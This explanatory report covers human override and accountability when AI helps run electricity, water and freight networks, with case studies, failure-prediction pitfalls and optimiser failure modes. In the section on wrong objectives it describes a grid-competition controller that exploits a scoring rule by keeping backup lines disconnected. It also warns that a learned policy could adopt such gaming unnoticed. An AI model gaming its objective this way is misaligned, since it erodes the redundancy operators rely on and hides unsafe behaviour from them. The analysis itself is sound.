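# Human override and accountability when AI helps maintain, route and restore critical infrastructure

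## What does AI do in energy, water and logistics networks, and who is in charge of it?

Electricity grids, water systems and freight networks are critical infrastructure, which means that losing their services soon endangers health, safety or the economy. Their operators, the companies and public bodies that run them, have controlled equipment by computer for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to that older software and is mainly used to estimate which equipment will fail, choose how power, water or goods should move, and plan how to restore service after an outage.

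What counts as AI is not always clear. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of AI in electricity transmission and distribution, starts from the definition in United States law. Under that definition, AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This includes a good deal of software that engineers were using long before anyone called it AI.

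A person overrides an AI system by rejecting, stopping or replacing what it recommends or does. How much an override matters, and who is accountable for the result, depends on how much authority the operator has given the software.

### The control room

A controller runs a network in real time from a control room. The electricity industry calls this person a "system operator" or "dispatcher". *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, divides the work of running a grid into three steps: knowing how much electricity customers will draw from moment to moment, scheduling generation to meet that demand, and identifying the lines that will carry the power. Controllers of the North American transmission grid pass an industry examination, train on their own network, and make operational decisions by consensus with colleagues. Controllers'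 legal duties differ between sectors and countries.

Controllers work through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. The central part of OT is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Field sensors send it a stream of measurements, called telemetry, such as a pressure, a voltage or the position of a switch. The SCADA system displays the measurements, raises an alarm when one leaves its normal range, and sends the controller's commands to the equipment. In an electricity control room, an energy management system uses the same data to calculate the present state of the grid and the states that would follow if something failed.

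Choi and colleagues think these tools are falling behind. The tools were designed for steady, dispatchable power stations, and early versions could not represent batteries. Upgrading can take years. The controller also has to follow more rules than anyone can memorize. The North American reliability standards ran to 1,926 pages, not counting regional standards and the utility's own procedures. Much of the case for AI in the control room is that controllers don't have time to read all this material when they need to act.

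The N-1 rule, which requires a network to survive the loss of any single major component, shapes nearly everything a grid controller does. Suppose two identical lines feed a city and each can carry 100 megawatts. If each is carrying 60 and one trips, the other has to take 120 and overloads. The pair may therefore carry only 100 megawatts in total, although their combined capacity is 200. Software that minimises cost will use up this reserve unless someone has written the rule in as a limit.

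### Three jobs

Predictive maintenance means estimating which equipment will fail, and when, so that operators can inspect or replace it before it does. Stewart and colleagues describe models that forecast which electricity transformers are likely to overload or fail in a coming heat wave. The next two examples are hypothetical. A water company might rank its buried mains by age, material and past bursts to decide which to dig up this year. A railway might measure the temperature of wheel bearings as trains pass, and use it to pull a wagon out of service before an axle fails.

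Routing means choosing flows, paths and schedules. A grid operator decides which power stations run and how much power each one generates. A water company might choose when its pumps fill the reservoirs, and a freight company might assign containers to trains and lorries.

Restoration is the ordered return of service after an outage, and choosing that order is difficult. Electricity crews have to decide which lines to repair and re-energise first. After a main bursts, a water company would isolate the break, refill the pipe, and test the water before customers drink it. A port that reopens after a storm has ships queuing outside and a yard full of containers, and clearing either in the wrong order can block the other.

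### Four kinds of system

Software for these jobs comes in four broad kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

- **Statistical risk models** learn from past records and put out a number: the chance that this transformer fails within a year, or tomorrow's demand at six in the evening. They change nothing by themselves. Somebody, or some other program, has to act on the number.
- **Mathematical optimisers** learn nothing. An engineer writes down a cost and a set of limits, and a solver searches for the cheapest plan inside them. A bare version for a grid is: minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ = D and |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l. Here gᵢ is the output of power station i and cᵢ its cost per unit, D is total demand, and fₗ is the flow on line l, whose limit is Fₗ. The N-1 rule adds a further set of limits, one for the flow on each line after each possible single loss. This is conventional software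 on most engineers' reckoning, even when a brochure calls it AI.
- **Learned control policies** map the state of the network straight to an action. A program tries actions in a simulator, collects a reward for good results, and adjusts itself over many attempts (reinforcement learning). Stewart and colleagues report that researchers have studied this for battery dispatch, network switching and the automatic adjustment of generators. They warn that a badly trained policy could violate grid limits, and that the training is only as good as the simulated grid.
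- **Language-model assistants and agents** work on text. An assistant answers questions from manuals and records. An agent goes further and carries out a chain of steps, such as searching a database, running a calculation and writing up the result.

Real products combine learned and conventional methods. Engineers have trained neural networks to imitate an optimiser's answers at much higher speed. Stewart and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation checks it before it takes effect. An incident in such a product could start in either the learned or the conventional part, and calling the whole product "the AI" hides which.

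### Four levels of authority

Who is in charge depends on how much authority the operator has given the software, not on the kind of software. The same forecast can be displayed on a screen for staff to act on or used to open a breaker automatically. Four levels of authority cover most cases. The table shows them using the example of a power line heading for overload.

| Level | What the software does | What the controller does |
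|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows that the line will overload in 20 minutes | Works out a remedy and carries it out |
| Recommends | Proposes less output from one power station and more from another | Judges the proposal and, if it is sound, enters the commands |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the commands and waits | Approves or rejects them |
| Acts unless stopped | Sends the commands and reports that it has | Watches, and intervenes if something looks wrong |

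The most important distinction in the table is between the last row, where software acts unless a controller stops it, and the rows above. If the controller is busy, absent or unsure, the software in the last row acts anyway, while at the other levels the network stays as it was. A less obvious difference separates recommending from acting after approval. A controller who carries out a recommendation enters each command personally and may notice that something is off, whereas approving a prepared batch takes one click.

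Machines in these networks have long acted without human permission. Protective relays, for example, disconnect a faulted power line in a fraction of a second, because no person could react in time. Relays are conventional devices with fixed settings that engineers can inspect and test one by one. Giving a learned model the same authority is a bigger step because it has no comparable list of settings to check.

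### What is running, and who vouches for it

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has tried Genie, a language-model system built by its software supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI). Genie deals with "outages", which here mostly means requests to take a line or a generator out of service for maintenance. Each removal leaves the grid with less backup, so staff have to check every request against everything else that is out of service.

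Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that, as of July 2025, staff in several departments read outage requests, looked up past records, typed figures into the grid software and ran calculations. Genie divides this work among agents. One picks out operational keywords from free-text notes and flags discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and others compile a nightly summary. CAISO's staff were then testing four agents separately because language models can hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements. An OATI executive told the outlet that California would be the first state to actively manage power outages with AI, which overstates the role of a tool that reads paperwork.

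In CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that Genie's suggestions will remain advisory and that controllers will still make the final decision. Genie therefore belongs at the "recommends" level.

Sources differ on whether Genie has left the pilot stage. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a prototype, while Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports from a 2026 conference panel that Genie is live in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, so this is a vendor's claim, but it is quite plausible, and he attributes the results to a presentation by CAISO's Gopinathan. However, the eight minutes measure the software's running time, while CAISO had set out to measure whether its staff spend less time on reviews.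 Khuhro says each day's outages require roughly 40 hours of analyst time, but he gives no figure for analyst time with Genie in use and no rate of missed problems. His article also mentions "autonomous agents", but the functions he lists for them are analysis, monitoring and advice. Events can trigger these agents, but human reviewers still make the decisions.

Stewart and colleagues make a stronger claim about the utility Entergy Louisiana, which they say uses smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are near failure, so that crews can replace them first. They also repeat a reported tally of 536 outages averted and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption saved, which they credit to the system's automatically rerouting power and cutting off faults. If that is right, the system is already in operation and acts unless someone stops it. However, the figures are second-hand,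 and the web address in the review's footnote for them leads to an article about a different company's planning software. A count of averted outages also depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, and the review gives none. Most importantly, the review does not separate predicting failures from rerouting power. Predicting a transformer's failure takes a statistical model and results in a work order for a crew, while conventional automation can reroute power around a fault with no learned component. The 536 outages are therefore weak evidence that an AI system is switching circuits in Louisiana.

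Lower on the scale, the claims are more modest and easier to accept. In each of the following three examples, AI informs people who then decide. Stewart and colleagues cite a March 2025 notice from the Californian utility PG&E that it was using outage prediction models to ready crews before a storm, and an August 2024 announcement by Austin Energy in Texas that its AI wildfire detection system was fully deployed. Southern California Edison has given its communications network engineers a chatbot that searches manuals and device data.

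The review also contains a table of commercial products as of July 2025. One category is autonomous grid control, in which AI adjusts protection settings and reacts to changes in frequency and voltage, with a Google-linked product as the example. The entry shows that a company offers the product, but not whether any utility has switched it on. Elsewhere in the review, Stewart and colleagues say that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation. The table's task categories are also a poor guide to how much authority a system has. Genie is listed under "Detection and Optimization (Control)", next to Entergy's system, although CAISO describes it as an adviser.

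### Research and plans

eGridGPT, the subject of the report by Choi and colleagues, is a research assistant for control rooms. The design has a language model analyse procedures and suggest actions, which a digital twin (a physics-based simulation of the grid) then tries out before the controller sees a recommendation. The researchers put a person at the end of the chain for two reasons: eGridGPT is not legally accountable, and it has no means of carrying out its own suggestions.

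The test they report is much narrower than the design. Grid operators keep one model of the network for real-time operation and another for planning, and the two often use different names for the same equipment. The team prompted Mistral 7B, a small language model, to match the names. They then simulated a real type of grid disturbance on the converted model and compared the power flow on a major path and the frequency at one high-voltage point with results from the operational model. The curves matched closely. This is a useful result for a clerical task whose answer can be checked, but it is not evidence that the assistant would give good advice in an emergency.

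In the same May 2024 report, Choi and colleagues judged that decision-support technology was not yet advanced enough to deploy in control rooms. Khuhro's account, if accurate, shows some progress since then, but most of what he describes is checking next-day requests, with hours to spare.

Other projects are further from use in the control room. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists applications of machine learning in operations and planning, including real-time recommendations to controllers, but the list does not establish that any of them is in use. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, planned pilots for the winter of 2025–26 of a tool to shorten the 18 to 27 months of studies that precede the connection of a new power station. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July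 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding the development of AI tools to manage grid operations and support controllers in real time.

All of this concerns electricity, and only some of it applies to other networks. A grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second. A water company has storage in its tanks and reservoirs, which often gives a controller hours to reconsider, and the drivers and yard staff who carry out a freight plan can query it. Giving AI the same level of authority can therefore carry quite different risks in different networks, and a utility's experience with Genie doesn't show how much authority water companies or railways have handed over.

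### Who chooses the software

Control over an AI system also depends on how the utility acquired it. Stewart and colleagues report that a utility may build its own system, buy a product that includes AI, or install field devices that contain it. Large utilities can try several tools on their own test beds and press a supplier for changes. Small utilities usually buy, and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. Some small utilities have still moved quickly to cloud services, and probably to AI along with them, because regulators watch them less closely than larger companies.

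Human override can be harder when AI runs in field devices, because controllers can only override decisions that reach the control room. The meter company Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid. Possible uses include fault detection and voltage optimisation. The design aims to make decisions locally and quickly, with less reliance on a central computer, so fewer decisions need to go to the control room.

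## Why do predictions of equipment failure go wrong?

Predictive maintenance is one of the safer uses of AI, because a model that only estimates the chance of failure leaves the decisions to people. But its mistakes are hard to notice. If the model ranks a weak water main's risk too low, a crew digs up a different street, and the error is discovered only if the main bursts and someone then checks the model's estimate.

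Using predictions to prevent equipment failures takes six steps. The operator gathers sensor readings and inspection records, and labels the equipment that failed in the past. A model trained on this history gives each item a risk score. Staff rank the items by score and issue work orders for those at the top, and crews carry out the repairs. Even a perfect ranking prevents no failures if staff don't issue the work orders or crews don't make the repairs.

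### Records and labels

Manholes that give access to New York's underground electricity network occasionally smoke, burn or explode. Around 2009, researchers at Columbia University and Con Edison, the city's power company, trained a statistical model to rank tens of thousands of Manhattan manholes by their vulnerability to these events. Con Edison used the results to help prioritise repairs. The model counts as AI in the broad sense, and it gave people information without controlling anything. The project is old by the standards of AI, but its builders documented the early steps unusually well.

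The data were poor. Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014) report that some records dated from the 1880s and that Con Edison's dispatchers had typed others as free text. Even working out which cables entered which manholes was hard, because the cable list came from the accounting department and the manhole locations came from a different source. Matching the two by manhole identifier worked for only about half of the cable records. The team raised this to about three-quarters by correcting spellings, trying the codes of neighbouring blocks, and ruling out matches that would have made a cable implausibly long. About 5% of the matched records still described cables too long to be real.

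Errors like these do the most damage at the top of the list. If the database assigns a manhole a few failures that happened elsewhere, the model scores it as very dangerous, and enough such errors can fill the top ranks with healthy manholes. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that gave experts a profile of each manhole so that they could remove outliers and discard features that only appeared to be predictive. The project's researchers concluded that cleaning the data mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. Matching records is still a separate task. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) lists among its contributors' tasks an audited mapping of a utility's recorded leaks to points in its network model.

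Labels also depend on the period chosen. To rank manholes for 2010, the Columbia team trained the model on records from before 2009, with the events of 2009 as labels, and applied it to records from before 2010. A period much shorter than a year would have contained too few events to learn from, and a much longer one would have made the predictions too coarse to use.

Predictions can also go wrong when crews replace equipment before it fails. Suppose a company lays a pipe in 1960 and removes it, still working, in 2015. The record is censored, meaning it shows that the pipe lasted at least 55 years but not how much longer it would have lasted. If staff label the pipe "did not fail", the model will underestimate the risk that similar pipes will fail. If they delete the record, pipes that burst will be over-represented in the data. Survival models, such as the Cox proportional hazards model,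 can use censored records. However, they generally assume that the reason for removing a pipe had nothing to do with its remaining life, and companies often remove pipes because they look to be in poor condition.

Preventive work can also change what a label means. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) describes a Con Edison programme to fit manholes with vented covers, which let gases escape and so make fires and explosions less likely. A manhole with a new cover may then have no recorded fires or explosions even though its cables are as bad as before.

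Missing sensors also distort the records, particularly if the operator put its sensors where it already expected trouble. At other sites, there may be no warning only because nobody was measuring. A sensor may also fail because the equipment beside it is overheating. If software then fills the gap in the readings with an average value, it erases that warning.

### Rare failures

Most equipment doesn't fail in a given year, so even a good model produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a water company has 10,000 pipes, of which 100 will fail this year. Its model flags 80% of the pipes that will fail and 5% of those that won't, which makes 80 correct warnings and 495 false alarms.

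| | Will fail | Won't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The company gets 575 alerts, of which 80 (about 14%) are for pipes that will fail. If its crews can inspect 200 pipes a year and choose them at random from the alerts, they will find about 28 of the 100 pipes that are going to fail (200 × 80/575). They won't reach about 52 others that are on the list, and the model missed the remaining 20.

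The model is still worth having. If the crews picked 200 pipes at random from the whole network, they would expect to find two, rather than 28. They would find more than 28 if the model's scores identified the riskiest of the flagged pipes and the crews inspected those first. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the model classifies 94.9% of the pipes correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would score 99%.

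False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 pipes were going to fail, the same model would flag 8 of them along with about 500 healthy ones, so fewer than one alert in 60 would be real. Staff who see dozens of false alarms in a row have good reason to stop trusting the list, and they may then ignore a real alert.

The Columbia team designed its training method around the limited number of manholes that crews could visit. A simple way to train a ranking is to minimise the number of misranked pairs, in which a manhole that had no event scores at least as high as one that did. But this treats a mistake at position 20,000 as seriously as one at position 20. The team instead minimised

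R = Σₖ ( Σᵢ exp(−[f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ)]) )ᵖ

where f is the risk score, i runs over the manholes that had an event and k over those that did not. The inner sum is large when a healthy manhole k outranks many that had events. Raising it to a large power p makes the worst of these cases dominate the total, so the training concentrates on keeping healthy manholes off the top of the list.

### Feedback and drift

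Inspection records are used to train the next version of the model. If crews inspect only the equipment the model flags, they find defects only there, and everything else is recorded as healthy. The new training data then appears to confirm the earlier model's predictions. Burst mains correct some of these errors because they are obvious whether or not the model flagged them, but equipment with hidden defects, such as corrosion or damp insulation, remains listed as healthy.

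The usual remedy is to inspect some unflagged equipment at random, but this takes a lot of work. In the invented example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged pipes will fail, so a crew would have to inspect about 470 of them to find one that will fail. That is more than two years' work for a company that can inspect 200 a year. Con Edison's inspection policy partly avoided this problem. According to *Reactive point processes* (2015), every manhole had a targeted inspection every five years whatever its rank, and workers also inspected manholes when other jobs took them there. The five-yearly inspections supply evidence about low-ranked manholes. The others are less useful for this because they cluster where there is already work to do.

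Even a well-built model can lose accuracy when conditions move away from those in its training data, a problem called model drift. *Reactive point processes* tested a newer model on about 53,000 manholes. Whenever a manhole had a serious event in 2010, the researchers counted how many other manholes the model had rated as more vulnerable that day. The model gave more weight to recent events and was competitive with an older one that used counts of past events. The researchers took this as a sign that the effect of a past event fades. A ranking that nobody updates will therefore become less accurate even if the network stays the same. The test measured only whether events happened in highly ranked manholes, so it doesn't show how many fires the resulting repairs prevented.

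Networks also change as utilities move components between circuits and demand shifts. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's load depends on its computing work, not on the weather or the time of day. A model trained to predict transformer failures when most of the strain came on hot afternoons could miss a transformer that a data centre overloads on a cool night.

### When is an inspection worth its cost?

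A risk score doesn't settle what to do. Let p be the probability that an item fails, L the cost of the failure, r the share of failures that an inspection and any repair after it would prevent, and c the cost of the inspection, including the average cost of those repairs. Without an inspection the expected cost is pL. With one it is c + p(1 − r)L. Inspecting is cheaper when

c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p × L × r > c.

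Suppose that a burst costs the invented water company £20,000, an inspection costs £500 and half of the failures are preventable. The company should then inspect any pipe whose probability of failure is above 5%. The average flagged pipe is well above that threshold, at 14%, while the average unflagged one is well below it, at 0.2%. On these figures, leaving 375 alerts uninspected costs the company about £334,000 a year, net of inspection costs, so it probably needs to add crews before it improves the model.

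The rule requires a probability, which many ranking models don't provide. The manhole model's scores rank the manholes, but its training method wasn't designed to estimate each one's probability of an event. A model that gives every item twice its true probability still ranks them correctly, but it wrongly puts many of them over the 5% line. An operator can check for this by taking all the items the model gave, say, a 10% chance of failure and seeing whether about a tenth of them failed.

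A wrong failure cost does more harm, because it changes the order of inspections. Take two more invented pipes, with r at one half and inspections at £300. Pipe A has a 10% chance of failing and a burst would cost £10,000, so inspecting it is worth £500. Pipe B has a 2% chance of failing, but it supplies a hospital and a burst would cost £100,000, so inspecting it is worth £1,000 and should come first. If the company's database assigns every burst the same £10,000, the value for B falls to £100, even though its predicted chance of failure is correct. That is less than the value for A and less than the cost of an inspection, so no crew visits B.

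Con Edison's ranking also left out the cost of repairs, as *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* (2011) points out, and so would any method that only predicts. The company had to work out the best repair route as a separate optimisation problem. An inspection also prevents nothing until the repair is done, which could take time. One of Con Edison's programmes dealt with extensive repairs that had been put on a waiting list.

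### Few checks in the field

Field evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that compare predicted and actual failures in water mains, transformers and railways are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence comes from a related problem, identifying which of the small pipes connecting buildings to water mains contain lead.

US rules required water systems to publish an inventory of their service lines by October 2024, and allowed predictive methods where a pipe's material was unknown. Digging costs far more per pipe than a model does, so utilities bought models. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (2026) examined the resulting records in New York State. In half of the water systems that used a predictive method, the recorded classification was the same for every pipe the method covered, so the record does not help utilities decide which of those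 pipes to dig up first.

This doesn't prove that the models failed, because the inventory contains what each utility filed, which may differ from what its model produced. For that reason, the study gives no accuracy figure and names no vendor. The fault could be in a learned model, in conventional software or in the way staff filled in a form. The study also concerns what pipes are made of, not when they will fail. But it convincingly explains why evaluations are so scarce. The vendor is in the best position to check a model, and the utility has little incentive to pay for a check that might invalidate an inventory it has already filed. The study found only one earlier validation of such models against excavation, in Flint, Michigan.

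### The North Hyde fire

Even a correct warning may not lead to a repair. On the night of 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a National Grid Electricity Transmission substation in west London that reduces the voltage of power from the national network. The fire cut off power to 71,655 customers, including Heathrow Airport, which closed. The official account is the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity supply and demand.

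The fire began in a bushing, an insulated connection that carries current into a transformer. Moisture had most likely got in and caused a short circuit, although the damage was too extensive for investigators to be certain. Almost seven years earlier, in July 2018, National Grid had taken oil samples from the transformer's bushings, and one showed moisture in category 1, the most serious level in the company's guidance. According to the guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault", and the transformer should have stayed out of service until staff replaced the bushing or put other safeguards in place. Staff recorded the reading in the company's online system, but nobody took the required action.

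Later procedures didn't catch the omission. In December 2020 National Grid issued clearer instructions on oil sampling, but these did not require anyone to go back over old results. The transformer was also due for basic maintenance, which the company scheduled and postponed repeatedly:

- It put off an outage planned for October 2021 in favour of work with a higher risk.
- It cancelled the next one, in October 2022, because of a problem with a neighbouring transformer.
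- In September 2024 a defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service.
- It then moved a date in May 2025 to November 2025 to make better use of its staff. The fire came first.

Basic maintenance did not include taking bushing samples, so even a completed visit might have missed the problem. But NESO says the transformer would have been switched off for the visit, giving staff a chance to take new samples.

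Because maintenance was overdue, National Grid required surveys for radio interference and excess heat every three months from December 2022. According to NESO, these surveys could not have detected the moisture, though they might have picked up its effects. The last surveys, in December 2024, raised no concerns, and the next were due three days after the fire. In terms of the inspection rule, these checks could prevent only a small share of failures from this kind of fault, however regularly staff carried them out.

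NESO's account attributes none of this to an AI system. The oil test gave the right warning and the database stored it, but the organisation did not make anyone act on the reading, and no later check revealed that it had not been acted on. North Hyde is evidence about AI only by analogy, but the analogy is close, because a predictive model that flagged the same bushing would have needed the same people to issue a work order and take the transformer out of service.

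A predictive model probably wouldn't have done better than the oil test. NESO found that National Grid had had no other fires in its oil-filled transformers and similar equipment in the previous five years, and that the last fire in a supergrid transformer in service was in 2013. A model trained on those five years would have had no examples of transformer fires to learn from. National Grid scored the transformer's ageing at 12.7 out of 100, where a score near 100 means the end of its working life. The score left out bushings because staff can replace them separately. It was a reasonable guide to when to replace the transformer, but a poor guide to its risk of fire. Continuous monitoring might have detected the fault as it developed. National Grid had the equipment for this at some sites, but had decided that North Hyde didn't meet the criteria, which included the age and past performance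 of the equipment there.

The consequences of a failure were also unclear. Heathrow knew that losing one of its three supply points would stop critical systems and that switching to the others would take hours. NESO, National Grid and the local distribution company all said they had not known this. Any of them ranking North Hyde by the consequences of a failure would have underestimated those consequences.

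In May 2025, National Grid was meeting its target of keeping at least 85% of its transformers within their normal maintenance cycle, with 697 out of 805. This kind of target counts every overdue transformer equally, so a company can meet it even when its most dangerous transformer is overdue.

After the fire, the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked for an independent audit. DNV (2025), an engineering consultancy, reviewed National Grid's records and inspected 20 substations. It found that policies were broadly in line with good practice, and it found no case among the assets with the worst health indicators in which human error had led to a missed intervention. National Grid had by then begun reviewing all its recorded oil samples, so the audit is less reassuring about the years before the fire than about 2025.

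DNV found that National Grid had taken bushing oil samples on time in 67 of 92 cases (72.8%), compared with 93.8% for samples from the transformers' main tanks. DNV considers a gap normal because bushing samples require an outage. It could not assess whether staff had completed work orders arising from an item's observed condition on time, because those orders had no required completion date, though it says National Grid is not unusual in this. Even if software turned every warning into a work order within seconds, an order without a due date could remain incomplete for years.

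In its March 2026 letter on the *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), Ofgem asked for better follow-up of deferred maintenance, more punctual bushing sampling and clearer wording in the bushing guidance. National Grid (2026) replied two days later that it had already reworded the guidance. It also said that a new asset management system, then in testing and due to go live in 2026, would be able to use advanced analytics. The system's target dates for repairing defects, which the company lists with scheduling and tracking, are probably more useful than the analytics, because North Hyde did not lack analysis.

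## When does a network optimiser give dangerous instructions?

Unlike a failure prediction, a network optimiser's output is an instruction, such as to run a power station at 300 megawatts or start a pump at midnight. If the software acts unless stopped, the instruction takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

The general problem is

minimise f(u) subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0

where u is the instruction, f(u) is its cost and x is the estimated state of the network, such as which lines are in service and how full the tanks are. Each entry of g is a physical limit, written so that zero or less means safe. For a line with a rating of 100 megawatts, the entry is the flow minus 100.

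A solver with no bugs can find the true minimum and still produce a dangerous instruction, whether or not AI is involved. The estimate x may be wrong, the constraints g may omit a limit, the objective f may measure the wrong thing, or there may be no instruction that satisfies every limit in the time available.

### Wrong state

In a hypothetical example, two identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, supply a city with 150 megawatts. The optimiser's model shows each line carrying 75. But one line is out of service, and the model still shows it as connected. The other line is carrying all 150 megawatts, 50% more than its rating. The optimiser might send the city more power, because its model shows 50 megawatts of spare capacity.

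The N-1 rule would have prevented this overload by capping the pair's total at 100 megawatts, which one line can carry alone. A reserve for future outages therefore also covers an outage that the model has missed, but only one. With the first line already out, losing the second cuts off the city's supply through this route, while the screen still shows a network that could survive that loss.

Flow meters can reveal the error, since a working meter on either line would read 0 or 150, not 75. Grid operators use a program called a state estimator to combine such readings with a model of the network. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) warns that modelling errors can cause false alarms or, worse, hide a condition that needs correcting.

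### Missing limit

Grid operators can overlook a limit when the work is split between departments. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that operators often set limits using one model and check for breaches using another. The studies behind the limits typically use a simplified network, while the real-time tools represent individual breakers. A flow that is dangerous only when certain breakers are open could therefore have no limit.

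Water pumping is a simpler example, again with invented numbers. A town uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour. Its tank holds 1,200 cubic metres, and electricity is cheap from midnight to 8 a.m. An optimiser minimises the cost of pumping, subject to a minimum pressure at customers' taps and a minimum of 100 cubic metres in the tank. The cheapest plan fills the tank by 8 a.m. and lets it fall to 100 cubic metres by midnight. If the pump then fails to start, the town has one hour of water left.

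A reserve limit of 600 cubic metres would give the controller six hours to react, but it would move 500 cubic metres of pumping a day into the daytime, when electricity is more expensive. If pumping takes 0.4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre and daytime electricity costs 10p more per kilowatt-hour, the limit adds £20 a day to the bill. Without it, the optimiser saves that £20 by leaving the controller five fewer hours to react.

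### Wrong objective

An optimiser gives no weight to anything missing from the formula it minimises. An example comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which software tries to keep a simulated grid running. In the 2026 edition, a simulated opponent disconnects lines at random times, but the rules cancel an attack on a region if any line it could attack there is already out of service.

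*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller program that exploits this rule by keeping one line disconnected in each region. Over 764 week-long scenarios, it faced 62 attacks and completed 706 scenarios, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed scenarios when the researchers switched this behaviour off. The researchers acknowledge that on a real grid the same behaviour would remove backup lines for no good reason, and that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the lost redundancy.

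People found this loophole and programmed it in. A learned policy rewarded for surviving could arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error, and nobody might notice. The rule also penalised reconnecting lines, which is good practice. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by one that took no action, because each reconnection exposed the region to attack again.

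### No feasible answer in time

Sometimes no instruction satisfies every limit, for example because power stations can't change their output quickly enough. At other times one exists but the solver doesn't find it before the deadline. In either case, the software has to return nothing, repeat an old plan or relax a limit.

Engineers often allow the last of these by adding a penalty:

minimise f(u) + w·s subject to g(x, u) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

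Here s is the size of the breach and w is the weight that penalises it. When there are several limits, the weights determine which one the program breaches first. In one part of the controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues built, the penalty is 5 for each megawatt over a limit that protects against a scheduled outage, and 50 for each megawatt cut from a wind or solar plant's output. The program will therefore accept a predicted overload after the outage to avoid wasting renewable power. That may be reasonable in a competition that rewards the use of renewable energy, but in a control room it would be a safety policy, and the duty-holder, the organisation legally responsible for safe service, should know who chose the weights.

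In the same study, a conventional optimiser running on its own completed only 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than half as many as doing nothing. In 485 of the failures, the simulator could not balance supply and demand while keeping generators within their output limits and ramp limits (how fast they can change output). The optimiser was still useful inside the full controller, which simulated the result of each proposal before acting on it. The controller completed 706 scenarios with the optimiser and 631 without it.

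One plausible explanation is that repeated small corrections use up the generators' room to adjust their output. When the full controller failed in this way, its generators could typically reduce output by only another 79 megawatts, compared with 151 in completed runs. But it failed in this way only seven times, and a feature meant to preserve that room had no clear benefit.

### Neural networks that imitate an optimiser

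Speed is the main reason to replace a solver with a neural network. The full version of the grid problem, AC optimal power flow, includes voltages as well as power and is slow to solve. Researchers therefore solve it thousands of times in advance and train a network, called a proxy, to reproduce the answers.

A proxy can be accurate on average and still produce plans that break limits, partly because the cheapest plan usually runs some equipment at its limit. Suppose the best plan loads a line to its maximum of 100 megawatts, and the proxy's errors are about one megawatt in either direction. The average error is 1%, but about half of the answers overload the line. Training also tends to minimise the average squared error, which gives little weight to rare mistakes, even large ones. An error of 50 megawatts in one case out of 100,000 adds 0.025 to that average, compared with 1 for an error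 of one megawatt in every case.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of proxy on simulated grids with 57 to 793 buses, or connection points. A "power" network predicts generator settings and leaves a conventional program to calculate the resulting flows. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give everything else. On the 300-bus grid, the power network's line-flow violations averaged 0.002 in normalised units, but the worst of the 5,000 test cases reached 1.20, 600 times the average.

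One remedy is feasibility repair, in which an optimisation step moves the proxy's answer to a nearby one that satisfies the limits, whereas a filter only blocks an unsafe answer. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) starts with the solution to a simplified problem, corrects it with a neural network, and then applies a repair step. The table compares its results with those of the two proxies.

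| Method | Speed gain over a conventional solver | Cost compared with the optimum | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power network (Giraud and colleagues) | 40 to 140 times | 96.9–99.8% match | At most 0.005 |
| Voltage network (Giraud and colleagues) | 6,780 to 60,397 times | 95.8–99.9% match | At most 0.029 |
| Network with repair (Chen and colleagues) | 40 times | Within 1% | About 0.0001 |

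The repaired answers have very small violations on average, but this average could also hide larger individual violations. The voltage network gains much of its extra speed by skipping the conventional calculation that keeps supply and demand in balance. On the 793-bus grid, it met total demand to within about 1%, but its match to demand at individual buses averaged only 89.5%.

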